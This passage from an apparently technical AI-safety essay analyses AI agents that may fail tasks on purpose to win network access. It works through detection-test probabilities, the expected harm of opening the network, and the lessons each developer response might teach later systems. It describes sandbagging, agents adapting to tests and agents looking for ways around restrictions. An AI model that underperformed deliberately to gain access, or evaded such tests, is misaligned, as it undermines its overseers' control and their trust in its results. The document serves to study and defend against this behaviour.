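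Nobody knows what share of failures are deliberate. UK AISI found no overt signs of sandbagging in a set of recent testing runs, which supports a low estimate. If only 1% of failures were deliberate, a flagged failure would have about a 12% chance of being deliberate. If 20% were, a failure that wasn't flagged would still have about a 7% chance.

The earlier check on the job should also change the initial estimate of the chance that the failure was deliberate. Suppose a trusted model can do 80% of the jobs that agents fail deliberately, but only 30% of those they fail honestly. If the trusted model succeeds at this job, the chance of deliberate failure rises from 5% to about 12%. A flag from the test then raises it to about 66%.

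A second test with the same accuracy would raise the 42% to about 91% if it also flagged the agent, or lower it to about 19% if it didn't. These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. In the auditing contest, the researchers trained one honest model to overuse double negatives, which set off the investigators' deception detectors. Running a similar detector again would probably have produced the same false alarm. After the rewording check flags an agent, training on a correct example is a better second test than a similar check, because it relies on a different sign.

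If the agent has adapted to a test, a clean result is very weak evidence that the failure wasn't deliberate. If the detection rate is 10% instead of 70% and the false alarm rate stays the same, a clean result lowers the probability of deliberate failure only from 5% to 4.7%.

### Weighing the harm against the lost work

Suppose every trusted attempt has failed, so the developer can finish the work only by opening the network. Let the finished work be worth 1, and let H be the expected harm from giving network access to an agent that failed on purpose. If p is the chance that the failure was deliberate, opening the network is worthwhile when pH is less than 1.

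| What the developer knows | Chance of deliberate failure | Opening the network is worthwhile if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| Clean result | 1.6% | 61 |
| No test | 5% | 20 |
| Flag | 42% | 2.4 |

The test affects the decision only when H is between 2.4 and 61. Below that range, the developer should open the network even after a flag, and above it, the developer should keep the network closed even after a clean result. If H is 10, opening the network without a test gains 0.5 on average, while opening it only after a clean result gains about 0.77, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about a quarter of the value of the work.

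Opening the network also has a downside when the failure was honest, because later systems may learn that failing leads to access. If this reduces the value of future work by 0.5, the limit on H after a clean result falls from 61 to about 31. If the reduction equals the value of the present job, opening the network is never worthwhile, however honest the agent is.

Investigating failures also discourages deliberate ones. In the failure test, the agent stopped failing on purpose once its expected loss from being caught, mK, exceeded 0.8. If the loss K is 2, the developer has to catch more than 40% of deliberate failures. With a test that catches 70% of the deliberate failures it examines, the developer has to investigate about 57% of all failures, chosen at random. But if agents lose their jobs because of a flag alone, some of them will be honest, so the developer should confirm the flag with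 a different test before imposing a serious penalty.

### What each response teaches

The developer has options besides opening the network or giving up on the update. Later systems may learn from logs, memory or training data how the developer responded. The table shows what they could then expect from failing.

| Response | What happens to the update | What a later system could learn |
|---|---|---|
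| Keep the restriction | It stays unfinished, or a person does it | Failing brings no extra freedom |
| Repair the cause | The developer copies the missing library onto the machine, and the agent tries again | Failing brings help with the job but no network access |
| Relax for one task | The agent finishes with the network open, and the developer then closes it | Failing brings brief access |
| Relax for a different system | Another system finishes with the network open | Failing gives the job, and the access, to someone else |
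| Wait for the scheduled review | It stays unfinished until then | Failing brings access later, if the review takes failures into account |

Keeping the restriction is the right response when a trusted system has finished the job under the same limits, because that system's work can replace the agent's. The downside is greater when the job really is impossible under those limits, because the developer goes without the work. An agent strongly disposed to finish the job may also start looking for ways around the restriction.

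When the restriction did cause the failure, repairing the cause is usually the best first step. For example, if the agent failed because it could not download a library, the developer can download the library, check it and put it on the machine, so the agent gets only what the job requires. This still rewards failure slightly, as the extra tractors rewarded the Gorky timber trusts for failing, and an agent may learn to report a missing file instead of looking for one. To discourage this, the developer can ask the agent to list the places it searched before the developer supplies anything. Repair is impractical when the agent needs many files that nobody can identify in advance.

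Relaxing a restriction for only one task greatly reduces the agent's reward for failing. In the earlier example, access for a single run was worth too little to the agent to justify failing deliberately. This protection works only if the developer closes the network afterwards. It is also not enough if the agent could do irreversible damage in one session, such as by sending confidential files to an outsider. The developer can reduce that danger by allowing access only to the website that holds the library.

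Relaxing restrictions for a different system gets the work done without giving the failed agent any extra access. An older model that is too weak to plan much harm might suit the job well. The failed agent still benefits if the other system shares its aims, so a newer version of the same model would be a poor choice. Switching systems also takes the job away from an agent that failed honestly, and if that matters to the agent, it may conceal future difficulties.

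Waiting for the scheduled review gives the developer time to run the tests and lets someone who is not under pressure to finish the update make the decision.

One failure is a poor reason to exceed a limit that protects against catastrophe. An α-buffer is the gap between the impact budget needed for useful work and the budget at which disaster becomes possible. A developer who has estimated this gap should stay inside it, even after a clean test.

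### When performance jumps after the restriction loosens

Suppose the developer opens the network and the agent immediately finishes the update. An honest agent that needed the library would do the same, so the success doesn't prove the earlier failure was deliberate.

Luck could also explain the improvement. Developers loosen restrictions after a failure, and an agent that finishes 60% of similar jobs has a 60% chance of finishing the next one even if the restrictions stay the same. The second attempt may be easier because the first one left useful files or notes.

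Testing a trusted model with the network closed and then open helps show how much the network matters. Suppose the agent finishes 3 of 10 similar jobs with the network closed and 9 of 10 with it open. If the trusted model goes from 2 to 8, the network probably explains both improvements. If the trusted model goes from 8 to 9, the network made little difference to it, and the agent's larger improvement needs another explanation. The agent might have been holding back, or it might be bad at searching a disk.

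To tell these explanations apart, the developer should close the network again and retest the agent on new jobs of the same kind, all of which a trusted system has finished without the network. The agent should start each job with no memory or files from the earlier attempts. A coin toss before each job decides whether the network will be open, and the developer truthfully tells the agent that its results will not affect later restrictions. For comparison, the agent does a second set of similar jobs under the old rule, where failing may open the network.

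If the agent finishes 8 of 10 closed-network jobs when failing gains it nothing, but only 3 of 10 when failing may open the network, inability cannot easily explain the low score. The developer should repeat the comparison on more jobs, because a gap that large between two sets of 10 arises by chance about 7% of the time. If the agent finishes about 3 of 10 under both rules, it is probably bad at working without the network, unless it suspects that its results still affect network access.
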